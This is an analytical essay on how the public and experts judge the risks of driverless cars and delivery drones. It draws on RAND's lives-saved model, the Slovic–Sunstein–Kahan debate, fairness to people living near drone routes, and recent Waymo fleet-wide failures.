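Most of the 1.1 million lives saved depend on the cars getting much safer after they go on sale. Suppose there would otherwise be 40,000 road deaths a year, and the cars' share of miles rises steadily to 80% over 40 years and then stays there. If the cars stayed only 10% safer, as they are at the start, they would save about 100,000 lives by 2070, roughly a tenth of the total.

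Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that autonomous cars could improve quickly without widespread use, because the cars learn from driving in varied conditions. Waymo's history suggests they were too pessimistic. Its cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and its recall in 2026 covered fewer than 4,000 vehicles. If a small fleet can get that good, a strict standard delays the benefits by less than 20 years. But Waymo's cars drove tens of millions of driverless miles on public roads while improving, and a regulator who insisted on near perfection first might have prevented that.

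Public fear also affects the result. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash, even by a fairly safe car, could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all. The report accordingly suggested a middle standard, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). (Kalra's husband was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.)

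The model is a good argument against demanding perfection from driverless cars. It is a weaker argument that the public is mistaken, because most uneasy people aren't insisting that the cars be perfect before anyone else can ride in them. The model also doesn't cover drones.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Paul Slovic, whose research produced the map of hazards, rejects the first premise. In his view, lay people care about whether those in danger agreed to the risk and have any control over it, whether it is shared fairly, and whether it could kill many people at once. A count of expected deaths leaves out all of these. He therefore concluded that experts and the public should each respect "the insights and intelligence of the other."

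Engineers who work on driverless cars partly accept that safety involves more than the number of crashes. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reproduces definitions from a white paper by several companies. Under these definitions, a car is safe if it poses no "unreasonable risk," as judged by society's moral concepts. Having fewer crashes than the average human driver is a separate idea, called positive risk balance. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a credible safety target should also consider who bears the risk, for example whether pedestrians and cyclists are in more danger than before.

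The newsletter essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a thought experiment in which driverless cars replace all human drivers and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Almost anyone would find this outrageous despite the 30,000 lives saved.

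The example shows that the total number of deaths isn't all that matters, but not that people should prefer the old world, in which 30,000 more people die. The sensible response would be to make the cars stop at red lights, and the outrage would be useful because it would force companies to do that.

For a more realistic case, suppose a drone base opens in a town of 50,000 people and makes 100,000 deliveries a year, each replacing a five-mile drive to the store. At the rate for human drivers used earlier, those drives would have caused 1.9 injuries a year, counting one per crash. If drones cause 5 injuries per million deliveries, they would cause 0.5 a year, and total injuries would fall by about three-quarters.

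Drones could pose a greater risk than driving did to a man who lives near the base and never orders anything. If half of the injuries from driving happened to someone other than the customer, and everyone in town was equally exposed, his risk from driving was 19 in a million per year. If a tenth of the drone injuries happen to the 500 people who live closest to the base, his risk from drones is 100 in a million.

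| | Customers drive | Drones deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries per year in the whole town | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Yearly risk to a resident near the base | 19 in a million | 100 in a million |
| Drones passing over his street each day | 0 | About 140 |

The last row assumes that a quarter of the flights use a route over his street, so a drone passes about every five minutes for 12 hours a day. He gets the noise and five times the risk, while his neighbor across town gets shampoo in half an hour and a safer road. He can object to this without misunderstanding any number in the table.

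A resident who lives under a drone delivery route doesn't automatically get a veto. Roads, airports and fire stations also burden the people who live beside them, and a town that let every such person block a project would have none of these. It would be fairer to spread the flights over more routes, or to pay those who bear the most. A fee of 50 cents per delivery would raise $50,000 a year, enough to give each of the 500 residents $100. If most of them would gladly take it, the town could have the drones and still treat residents fairly. If they would refuse even a much larger sum, the burden is greater than the injury figures suggest.

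The same reasoning favors Waymo. According to Sataua, the company reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had. A pedestrian who never rides in a Waymo still benefits when one replaces an ordinary car, so on the evidence so far, the fairness argument is much weaker against driverless cars than against drones. The main exceptions are road workers and people who lose their jobs.

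Sunstein replies to Slovic that values explain only part of the disagreement. He accepts that people reasonably care about suffering and about risks that fall on the poor. But he thinks that experts often know facts that ordinary people don't, and that ordinary people are more likely than experts to neglect probability.

One of the studies he cites compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste and from radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses. People told that the two risks were identical still saw the nuclear waste as much more threatening. The effect was about as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Slovic could say that people want more protection from a danger that a company creates than from a natural one, which is reasonable. But that doesn't explain why they also considered it a greater threat, so Sunstein has the better argument on that point.

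Sunstein's reply doesn't work against the man near the drone base, who hasn't neglected anything. Sunstein agrees that an unfair distribution of risk matters, so his own view allows for the man's objection.

### Values, mistakes and who should decide

Dan Kahan, who thinks cultural values shape people's factual beliefs about danger, goes further than Slovic in criticizing Sunstein. Sunstein wanted expert agencies, protected from political pressure, to make more of the decisions about risk.

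Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that handing the decision to experts would remove a real dispute about values from democratic politics by treating one side as confused. Kahan and Slovic add in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that worldviews influence experts too, so the experts' decision wouldn't be neutral.

Sunstein answered that culture's influence on beliefs is mostly another form of limited rationality. According to *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, he thinks culturally influenced beliefs deserve no more respect than those produced by any other bias. If a woman's only reason for believing that Waymo's cars crash more than human drivers is that she dislikes Waymo's parent company, her belief isn't based on evidence about crashes.

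Each side is right about a different part of her position. Her belief about crashes is false, and a commitment to democracy doesn't require a regulator to act on it. But she may also think that one company shouldn't control how a city gets around, which is a political opinion that better crash data wouldn't refute. In practice, people seldom separate the two, and at a public meeting about safety she has a reason to present her political opinion as a concern about crashes.

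Kahan himself defended Sunstein in a 2005 blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, arguing that a debate about costs and benefits may help people with opposed values avoid fighting over whose vision of society the law should endorse. For example, a council divided over technology companies might still agree on a noise limit and a maximum number of flights.

Even a mistaken fear can give a government reason to act. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein points out that fear is unpleasant and causes other harms, so reducing it is worthwhile if the benefits exceed the costs. This supports cheap measures, such as publishing flight paths, more readily than a ban. Sunstein also warns that quoting low probabilities often doesn't calm people, and that discussing a remote danger can increase worry even when most of the discussion is reassuring. He suggests that officials may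 do better to change the subject or stress the benefits. This advice is uncomfortable because officials hiding a real danger would do the same.

### Caution when nobody knows the odds

The overreaction argument depends on an estimate of expected harm, which nobody can yet make for rare accidents. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that showing how reliably driverless cars avoid deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, or in some cases hundreds of billions. Waymo's total mileage is still near the bottom of that range.

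Sunstein makes an exception for cases where people can't assign a probability. They might do well, he writes, to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. But maximin doesn't always favor caution. The worst outcome of allowing driverless cars might be a mass failure that kills hundreds of people, while the worst outcome of blocking them might be the half-million deaths in RAND's comparison. The rule favors caution more clearly for a service that saves people a short trip to the store, because little is lost by starting slowly.

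Shared software is one reason for caution. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each one independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. About one car stalls each day, and traffic goes around it. In a second fleet of the same size, cars never stall individually, but each day there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a shared fault stops all of them. Both fleets average one stalled car a day, but only the second could paralyze the city. The second fleet also has a 69% chance of getting through its first year without a stall (0.999^365 ≈ 0.69). An average calculated from past incidents could therefore make the more dangerous fleet look safer.

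Waymo's cars have failed in groups several times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections around the city. The company said its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many requests came in at once that staff were slow to respond. The software and human backup were adequate on an ordinary day, but not when many cars had the same problem at the same time.

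On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers inside (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Nobody reported an injury. In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and blocked traffic (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

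These events are better evidence of disruption than of danger to life. The cars mostly stopped, which is usually the safest way for them to fail, though a stopped car can still delay an ambulance. Human drivers also get stuck in floods and holiday traffic. It is more worrying that several Waymos entered the same freeway work zone, because those cars kept moving. There is no documented case of a shared fault causing many driverless cars to injure people at once, but the cars have only been in service for a few years, which is too short a time to rule one out.

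More exposure makes such a fault less likely, but new conditions can reveal it. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands to 15 cities, its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are going to expand. That standard is stricter than a comparison of averages, and it makes some sense as protection against errors nobody has seen yet.

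Caution should change with the evidence. It should be greater for a drone company with no published flight hours than for Waymo on city streets, and greater for Waymo's first winter in a snowy city than for its eighth year in Phoenix. It should also decline as safe miles accumulate, so someone who is as worried after 10 billion safe miles as after 10 million isn't responding to uncertainty.

### Reactions that are mistaken on any view

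False beliefs about accident rates are errors, whatever a person values. Slovic and Kahan could both agree that it is a mistake to think Waymo's cars injure more people per mile than average drivers in the same cities. Americans who told YouGov that an average driver was safer than a driverless car were very probably wrong if they had Waymo in mind.

Supporters of the machines make factual errors too. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) recounts that, after a fatal crash, Tesla announced that about 900,000 lives a year would be saved worldwide if every car were as safe as a Tesla. Many of the 1.25 million people killed on the world's roads each year are on motorcycles, in old cars or on bad roads, so much of the difference in safety has nothing to do with Tesla's technology. It is also a mistake to judge one company's machines by another's record, whether that record is good or bad.

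Another error is to expect perfection from machines but not from the alternative. Sunstein notes that people will pay much more to reduce a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%, though both prevent the same amount of harm. People may still want to hold machines to a very high standard, for the reasons above. But demanding that driverless cars never kill anyone while accepting tens of thousands of deaths a year from human drivers makes sense only if the people killed by human drivers matter less.

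People can also make a mistake in what they do instead. Someone who turns down a Waymo and takes the train probably gives up no safety, but driving home after several drinks is much more dangerous for the driver and everyone else on the road, including people who had no say in the decision.
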